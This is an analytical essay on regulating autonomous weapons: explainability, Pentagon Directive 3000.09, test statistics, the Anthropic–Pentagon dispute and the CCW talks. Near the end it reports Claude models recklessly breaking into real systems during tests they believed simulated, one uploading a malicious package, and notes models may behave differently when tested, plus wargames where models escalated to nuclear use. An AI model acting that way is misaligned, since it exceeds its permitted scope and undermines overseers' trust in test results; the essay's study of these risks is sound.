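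An explanation produced after the attack could help engineers correct the fault, but it could not show that the commander had known about it beforehand. If the law is to hold commanders responsible, someone has to look for such faults before the weapon is used and tell the commanders the results.

*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the campaign group Article 36, proposes a legal requirement that people be able to understand and explain how a weapon works. It notes that civilian rules already impose similar duties on automated data processing, including duties towards people harmed by it. In weapons law, the requirement would prohibit some kinds of system, give national reviewers something to check during development, and make it easier to judge how armies use the systems that remain lawful.

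Such a rule would not depend on proving that opacity always makes a weapon unpredictable, but its drafters would have to decide how much explanation is enough. *Through a Glass, Darkly* asks whether a commander would have to understand how each node of a system is connected. That standard would exclude nearly every weapon with a neural network. If any heat map were enough, a manufacturer could comply with pictures as uninformative as those of the husky and the flute. A text from PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, instead calls for users to be able to reasonably foresee how a weapon will react. A good test record might satisfy that requirement without any explanation.

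### Handlers and dogs

Wood argues that users need to be able to predict what a weapon will do and work well with it, while explanations mainly help the people who design it or look for faults in it. If a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the attack. An explanation written in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light at which the weapon might encounter a target, so it would be either incomplete or too long to use. A supervisor could read explanations during an attack, but might have only seconds.

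Wood also distinguishes between predicting exactly what a drone will do and predicting how it will respond if it meets a particular obstacle or person. Users need the second kind of prediction. The first is impossible in an unmapped tunnel, for a drone or a soldier, because nobody knows what is down there.

Wood thinks a dog handler is the best model for this kind of knowledge. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his Labrador, Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to reach it first. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs sniff, but would be worse at predicting what Buddy will do. Wood thinks explanations could even do harm if armies came to believe that anyone with general training could operate an explainable system, or treated explainability as a formality.

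Wood's main example of a failure that did not involve opacity is the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units. This supports the claim that good teamwork is necessary, but not that it is enough when a weapon's users cannot find out what it has learned.

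In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) describes how handlers might work. They would join while engineers were still training the system, see what kinds of mistakes it made and try to trick it. They would decide whether it was safe to use on a mission, bear responsibility for the outcome, and help to investigate faults afterwards.

This would probably make users better at predicting the system, but the comparison with dogs has limits. A frightened dog shows its handler that something is wrong, whereas the tank recogniser can give a horsebox a high score without any sign of doubt. Engineers may also replace the software after a few weeks, as Ukrainian developers do, so a handler's experience may be with an older version. Wood acknowledges another difference, which is that an error in shared software can affect many weapons at once. He also accepts that explanations could help a handler who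 already knows the system well or give them a false sense of security, and that only research on real teams can settle which is more likely.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, by Wood and Andrew Rebera, is more cautious about using such weapons at all. Its default is not to deploy an opaque system. A commander should consider one only when decisions are coming so fast that they will exhaust his or her capacity for judgement, and when neither simpler systems nor other people can take over enough of the work. Commanders who know little about how the system works should limit it to certain areas and times, and those without even a minimal understanding should not use it.

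This advice allows delegation just when the commander is close to exhaustion and least able to set sensible limits. Wood and Rebera even argue that commanders who have delegated properly should end the day with almost no judgement left, which would leave them little to draw on if the weapon began to make mistakes. It would be safer to set the limits in advance, when there is time to consult the engineers.

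### A good record in the wrong place

The disagreement matters most when an army moves a reliable system somewhere new. Suppose the recogniser that relies on mud has made no errors on 3,000 test pictures from wet farmland, and its handlers have worked with it there for a year. The army then sends it to a dry district where the only mud is around the wells.

The test record supports an error rate below one in a thousand, but only on wet farmland. Good handlers know a new environment can cause trouble, so they might keep the weapon back or restrict it to a small area. But they may not suspect the mud, because in their experience tanks and mud have always appeared together. Engineers who examined the network as Kwik and Van Engers recommend would know before the move that it uses mud to recognise tanks. They could warn the commander that the system will miss tanks on dry ground and might attack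 tractors at the wells.

The engineers would still have to test the second prediction, but the explanation makes the test much shorter. Suppose one vehicle in a hundred in the district is a tractor at a well, and the recogniser mistakes half of these tractors for tanks. The chances that a test reveals no such mistake are:

100 vehicles chosen at random: (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)^100 ≈ 61 per cent

10 tractors on muddy ground: 0.5^10 ≈ 0.1 per cent

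The random test would probably miss the fault, while the ten chosen tractors would almost certainly expose it. Without an explanation, engineers would need to test about 600 random vehicles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such mistake. They can therefore learn to predict the system without an explanation, but only through a large local trial. In a war they may not have time for one, and the enemy may control the ground where they would have to hold it.

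Explanations also have gaps. If the engineers examined only the body, the barrel and the mud, they would not know how the network responds to a hot metal water tank on a farmhouse roof. A local trial or a handler trying to trick the system might reveal that problem.

Wood is right that the commander does not need to understand the network in this case. An instruction not to use the weapon near wells would be enough, and a commander could follow it under pressure. But someone must first discover the reason for that instruction, so Kwik and Van Engers have a good case for requiring engineers to look for it before the weapon leaves the farmland.

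## Pentagon rules for testing autonomous weapons and the dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets out who must look for such faults before a weapon is used in war. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The requirements below come from the 2023 text.

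The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires most new kinds to pass a special review. In 2026 there was also a public dispute over how far tests can justify trust in such weapons, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its language models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the models were not reliable enough.

### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take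 it outside the original approval.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt or outside the directive altogether. Applied to familiar examples, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Weapon | Category in the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a lorry its pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Supervised local defence | No |
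| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself | Non-lethal and non-kinetic, against equipment | No |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Outside the directive | No |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The exemption for local defence covers weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must be able to step in, and the targets must be equipment, not people. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns involved a weapon of this kind, and its operators had little real chance to correct it. The exemption therefore relies on supervision in some of the situations where supervision is weakest, although exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

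In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the special review, according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

### What a weapon must show in tests

Testers must establish that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Engineers can enforce such limits with runtime assurance. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and check that the weapon can withstand cyberattacks.

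The directive also requires designers to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, to a degree that suits the possible consequences of a wrongful attack. Operators need a display they can readily understand, which shows the system's status and which actions it will take by itself. This is close to Wood's recommendation of explanations for specialists and predictability for users. But the directive does not define an adequate explanation, so a reviewer could accept a heat map or insist on much more.

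The Pentagon's rules also set no maximum failure rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the risk of wrongful attacks must fall to "acceptable levels". The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee minimum thresholds. A single number for every weapon would make little sense, because a ship's gun failing in empty ocean is less dangerous than a drone failing over a town. But without any number, outsiders cannot tell how much testing is enough.

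Before a weapon enters service, its developers must also demonstrate that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. After each change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. These two requirements are hard to meet together in a learned system, because retraining may alter behaviour unrelated to the original fault.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

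A Pentagon directive requires that people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase ambiguous when it rewrote the directive.

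The phrase does not require a person to approve every target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 rewrite that Pentagon policy had never required a "human in the loop". A commander could meet the standard by studying a weapon's limits, choosing an area and a time in which it should work well, and launching it. The commander's judgement is then made before the attack and can be no better than their prediction of what the weapon will do.

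Reviewers can check two requirements. The weapon's design, controls and crew training must together make such judgement possible, and operators must understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. A Patriot crew with the training of 2003 would probably not meet the second requirement. The word "appropriate" lets a ship's crew facing missiles work differently from a drone unit with an hour to plan, but because of it two reviewers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

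In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would make the phrase more specific. According to Liang, the bill would require weapons to have a way for people to supervise and stop them, a fail-safe that returns them to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also write the review process into law and create a central record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

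### The 2026 revision and the smaller test office

Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to do so and must review the directive every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported concern among congressional Democrats that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input.

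The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Explainability is not on that list. The updated directive has to be consistent with the memorandum, which allows the Pentagon to keep the 2023 wording on explanation but does not require it.

The Pentagon has reduced its independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major weapon programmes and judges the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He described some of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang.

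The armed services still run their own tests, so the cuts do not prove that any particular weapon has been tested too little. But the services also want their weapons to enter service on time, and the office exists partly to give Congress and the secretary a second opinion. It now has half as many people for this work, while the Pentagon is buying more systems that are hard to test.

### How much a clean record proves

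Even a generous test programme runs into the statistical limit that applied to the tank recogniser's test pictures: *n* independent trials without a failure support, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about 3/*n*. The exact bound, *p*, is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is good once *n* reaches a few dozen. To support a failure rate ten times lower, testers need ten times as many trials:

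| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

The bound is an upper limit on the true failure rate, not an estimate of it. A weapon that fails once in 200 trials on average has a 22 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row, so its test record might look identical to that of a weapon that never fails. A single failure in the series raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 per cent for 300 trials. If engineers repair the fault, they have to restart the count because they are testing a new version.

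Rare errors can matter a great deal in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense systems made about one wrongful engagement per 20,000 friendly flights. To show in advance that a system would do no worse, testers would have needed 60,000 trials with friendly aircraft and no wrongful engagements, more than the number of coalition flights in the campaign. They could simulate that many flights quickly, but the results would apply to the real weapon only to the extent that the simulator was accurate.

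### Weather, enemies and new versions

The rule also assumes that each trial gives fresh information, and weapons tests rarely do. Suppose an army flies 300 drones over three clear days, 100 a day, without a failure. If fog makes the recogniser fail, all the drones that fly on a foggy day are likely to fail together. For faults of that kind the army has three independent trials, one for each day. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 63 per cent:

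1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

When drones share a fault, the average failure rate also doesn't show how many can fail at once. Suppose the fog comes on one day in 100 and the army sends out 1,000 drones every day. The average failure rate is 1 per cent, the same as if ten drones failed at random each day. But the army would see no failures for weeks and then lose control of 1,000 attacks in a single day. A thousand human pilots are much less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

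An enemy can make a rare failure common. Suppose one camouflage pattern in 1,000 fools the recogniser. A test with 300 random patterns has a 74 per cent chance of missing all such patterns. An enemy who captures a drone can try patterns until one works, then paint it on every vehicle. The failure rate measured on random patterns would then no longer apply. This is why the directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries, though testers can only imitate the tricks they think of.

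New software causes a similar problem. If engineers release a version every six weeks and want to support a claim that each one fails at most 1 per cent of the time, they need about 2,600 trials a year without a failure. If they test each update only 30 times, the best limit they can support is about 10 per cent. Older results still have some value when an update changes one readable rule, because engineers can work out which situations the change affects. They usually cannot do this when an update retrains the model's weights.

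The White House memorandum defines reliability as performance "under given conditions", and robustness as performance that holds up in varied circumstances, including some outside those the designers intended. The 3/*n* rule measures only reliability. To assess robustness, engineers need tests designed to find weak points, some understanding of what the network relies on, and records from actual use. The Senate's proposed record of near misses would help provide those records.

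### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's main product, Claude, is a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. When connected to other software, such a model can also issue commands as an agent. In a weapon system, it could read reports and sensor data, choose targets and assign drones to attack them. If it only ranked targets for an operator to choose from, the directive would treat the system as semi-autonomous and would not require senior review.

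American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

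That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Pentagon officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

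At a meeting with Amodei two days earlier, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The immediate disagreement was therefore more about who could set the limit than about a weapon the Pentagon had said it planned to build.

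### The government's measures

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge in California later said that the second threat treated the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

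Anthropic refused, and the government acted within hours. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

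Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the official justification in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also warned that the model could drift as Anthropic introduced new data.

Unrebutted evidence in the California case contradicted much of this. Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. An installed model does not change by itself. To improve Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before approving it. Michael's fear of drift therefore seems misplaced, but the retesting problem is most severe when the whole model is replaced.

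The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Many observers read this as a response to the Anthropic case, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the two designations rested on different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. A message Michael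 sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, also counted against the Pentagon. He wrote of a possible contract, "I think we are very close here."

The other case concerned a 2018 law on federal purchasing, which refers to the risk from "any person", not only an adversary. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said there was still a concern that the model was "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

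On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling left in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

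The government thus used opacity to support its case, which is odd given what the two sides wanted. If a black-box model is too unpredictable to trust on a military network, that objection is even stronger for one that selects targets. It also applies to the models of Anthropic's competitors. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

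### Is the reliability claim right?

Anthropic knows more than anyone else about how Claude was trained and how it fails, but it also has a reputation for caution to protect. The court's account of its exchanges with the Pentagon includes no failure rate. Anthropic can still defend its claim without showing that Claude would often attack the wrong people. It is enough that nobody has shown that Claude would rarely do so. To support an error rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 realistic trials without an error, and they would have to repeat them for each new model.

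Long tasks add to the difficulty. If a model gets each decision right 99 per cent of the time and an operation takes 20 decisions, the chance of at least one error is about 18 per cent:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

Some errors would be harmless and the model might correct others, but a high score on single questions is weak evidence of how well the model would perform in a long operation without supervision.

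Wargames provide some direct evidence of how language models make military decisions. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 turns. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models a crisis between the United States and China that 214 national security experts had also played. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' choices changed little when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were poor substitutes for real people.

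The concern also applies to newer models. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to surrender or fully give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and won none of them, but with a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have badly mispredicted how it behaved under one.

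These studies are clearly limited as evidence about weapons. They concern strategy, not whether a model can distinguish a tank from a tractor. The games also involve no real deaths, and a model may treat them as fiction and act more boldly. The deadline result seems the most relevant, because a detail that a tester could easily leave out changed behaviour substantially.

Recent security tests have also cast doubt on the assumption that a model would be more careful in reality. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic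 concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

People made the original mistake here, and four incidents among an unknown number of tests do not give a failure rate. But the cases undermine the assumption, behind all the arithmetic above, that a system behaves the same way in trials and in use. A language model can classify its situation as a test or as real use, and that may affect what it does. A model in a weapon might treat a real village as part of an exercise. It might also behave more cautiously in trials than in combat, in which case even 30,000 clean trials would overstate its safety.

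Some evidence favours the Pentagon. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Models have also improved quickly since February, and a language model could turn out to make fewer errors than exhausted soldiers. These are reasons to revisit the question with each new model, and Amodei left room for that by referring to "today's technology". But they do not replace the missing trials, and on the present evidence Anthropic's claim about reliability is right.

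### Who decides what is lawful

The Pentagon's main reply is that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how the country fights, and a supplier should not be able to forbid a use that the law permits. This argument does not depend on how reliable Claude is. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty if a company reserves control over software that a mission depends on.

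This argument has merit, since armies do not normally ask a missile's manufacturer for permission to fire it. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits, which would be unworkable in a battle. But a fixed restriction in a contract creates less uncertainty than a supplier who decides case by case, because the Pentagon can read the restriction in advance and buy something else for the forbidden use. Lin and Thayer accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier and that Anthropic may decline its business.

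It is also less clear which uses are "lawful" than the Pentagon's position suggests. The laws of war require commanders to foresee and limit the effects of an attack, so using a weapon they cannot predict may be unlawful. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the Pentagon alone would judge whether commanders can predict a weapon, and it would do so with a smaller test office. Most of the rules that would guide that judgement are in Directive 3000.09, which is policy and not statute. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive them without asking Congress or its suppliers, unless Congress puts them into law as the Senate committee has proposed.

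## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty would be harder to change than a Pentagon directive, and it would bind other countries' armed forces too. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In September 2026 the parties' experts agreed on a first detailed text, but only after removing most of its wording on predictability and explainability.

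### From 2014 to November 2026

The parties decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and held the first in 2014. In 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which adopted 11 general principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). Because this wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft.

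The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it repeatedly over 30 days of formal meetings. Support for basing a treaty on it grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a joint statement by 42 countries in September 2025. The number of supporting countries passed 70 during the March 2026 session, as Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

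The group adopted its final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the report for omitting some of the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

That decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft it and will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss hosts called the agreement a "significant step forward", while the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate.

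The missing word may matter less than the campaigners fear. Delegates can draft the same clauses under either verb, and the consensus rule would have let Russia block a treaty even at the end of formal negotiations. But Russia can now block one without going back on anything it agreed to.

### The December 2025 draft

In December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems considered a draft that bans the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Anticipating effects and limiting them are separate requirements. A commander who correctly predicts that a weapon will attack every lorry in a province has anticipated its effects but not limited them.

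The draft also lists measures to control a weapon's effects, which it says states "should" take, whereas the ban is absolute. States should restrict the types of target, the length of the operation, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. They should ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's involvement, including by learning during the mission. They should also be able to switch it off in time, or fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

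The draft asks states to make sure, through testing and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, and to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". It does not use the words "predictable" or "explainable".

### How the wording on predictability and explainability disappeared

The next versions were more explicit. The chair included predictability, reliability and traceability in a draft of 5 June 2026 and then in the draft final report. By August the ICRC was urging states to keep a paragraph that required these three qualities and explainability.

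*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made United Nations transcript, records that delegations at the final session disagreed over that paragraph. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama supported it. Ukraine, which uses more of this technology in combat than almost anyone, called its requirements of predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want them. Other delegations asked how predictable a weapon had to be. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore wanted to qualify the requirements with "adequately" or "sufficiently".

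Britain objected that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning. It understood "traceable" to mean that people can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's output, which overlaps with "explainable", and it proposed keeping only "explainable".

A delegation from Utrecht University suggested spreading the paragraph's substance through the rest of the text if the paragraph failed. The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects already covered predictability, the paragraphs on testing covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand the weapon covered explainability. Only traceability needed a new sentence, about keeping logs.

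The paragraph failed, and the fallback only partly worked. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held a week later, records several complaints. Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba regretted that the final text no longer mentioned predictability and reliability, and Norway and Cuba also mentioned explainability. Brazil wrongly claimed that the words had been in every previous version; the December draft lacked them. Brazil also said the final text failed to recognise the prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. The ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had found broad support but "was not retained". Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for fundamental changes at the last minute.

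| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text, as delegates described it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Use banned | Specific ban not retained (ICRC, Brazil) |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | States should set them | Some basic measures of control (Norway), but no specific operational guidance (ICRC) |
| Weapon changing its own mission parameters | No significant change without a person | Left out (France, Norway) |
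| New legal review after a modification | States should carry one out | Left out (France, Ireland) |
| Understanding of likely effects | States should ensure it | Still required (chair) |
| "Predictable" and "explainable" | Absent | Absent, after appearing in the summer drafts |

Existing law still applies, so indiscriminate attacks remain illegal, and Panama put on record that nobody may interpret the new text as weakening that rule. But the talks lost an agreed statement of what the rule means for autonomous weapons, and producing one was a large part of their purpose.

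The text's wording on the human role also reflects a compromise. According to Varella, the United States refused in March to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Delegates describe the September text as requiring "control and human judgment". In that word order, "human" applies to "judgment" but not necessarily to "control", which may be why both sides could accept it.

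### What states want

The United States welcomed the September text but said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It proposed expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Jurist reported that in November it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

Russia sees no convincing case for any new restriction. It argues that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. That last position would make it hard for a state to object that another's control is too weak.

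Turkey joined the consensus but read its conditions into the record, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It said that the text creates no new obligations, should not become a step towards a treaty, and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The last point is reasonable for a weapon that acts within narrow limits set by a person shortly beforehand, but it leaves open how wide the limits may be.

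Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Most want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Singapore shares the long-term aim but warned that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons.

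Singapore's warning is hard to dismiss, but waiting for those states has a drawback too. To reach consensus with them, negotiators have already dropped the clauses that would have restricted them most. There is a precedent for going ahead without them. In 1997 frustrated CCW members helped to ban anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty, which made the weapon much less respectable even though the United States and Russia never joined. But several of Russia's neighbours have since left that treaty because they fear a Russian attack, so the precedent also supports Singapore's case.

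The ICRC has asked since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those that target people, and it repeated both demands in August, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). Under its proposal, the remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes.

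The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck". This is too sweeping. It is true of a drone that roams a city, but the crew of a ship's gun in empty ocean has a good idea of what the gun will hit. The ICRC seems to accept this, since it proposes restricting some weapons rather than banning them all.

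### One weapon at sea and another over a city

Two imagined weapons help to test what the drafts would allow. (For UNIDIR, Lopez Conte (2026) has compiled a whole catalogue of realistic cases for this purpose, the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* of such weapons.)

The first weapon is a drone that uses an opaque neural network to recognise warships. A navy confines it to a square of open sea, ten kilometres on each side, for one hour and allows it at most two attacks. The second is a group of drones with hand-written rules that an engineer can follow from start to finish. An army releases them over a large city for a week to attack military lorries.

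A rough estimate of the danger needs only two numbers:

expected wrongful attacks = civilian objects encountered × share that the weapon mistakes for targets

Suppose a civilian vessel enters the square once every 20 hours on average, and the network mistakes one vessel in 50 for a warship. The expected number of wrongful attacks in the hour is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Even if the network mistook every vessel, the number would be at most 0.05. The drones over the city see 200,000 civilian vehicles a day, or 1.4 million in the week. If their rules are wrong about only one vehicle in 100,000, they will make 14 wrongful attacks.

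One mistake at sea could still be worse than all 14 in the city if the vessel were a crowded ferry, so the navy would have to check for ferries before launch. It can do so because the area is small and the hour is about to begin, whereas the army cannot check on Monday who will be standing next to a lorry on Thursday.

Under the December draft, the sea weapon would probably be lawful and the city weapon would not. The army could explain every rule the city weapon follows, but it could neither anticipate nor limit the weapon's effects. The summer wording on explainability would have made the sea weapon's legality less certain, since the navy cannot explain why the network classifies something as a warship. With "adequately" in front of "explainable", the navy might argue that good test results and a narrow mission were enough. The word "sufficiently" in the ICRC's formula leaves room for a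 similar argument.

Under the September text, a lawyer would have to judge the city weapon mainly by the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. The weapon would very likely still fail, but the army could dispute more of what the law requires of a week-long mission than it could have under the December wording.

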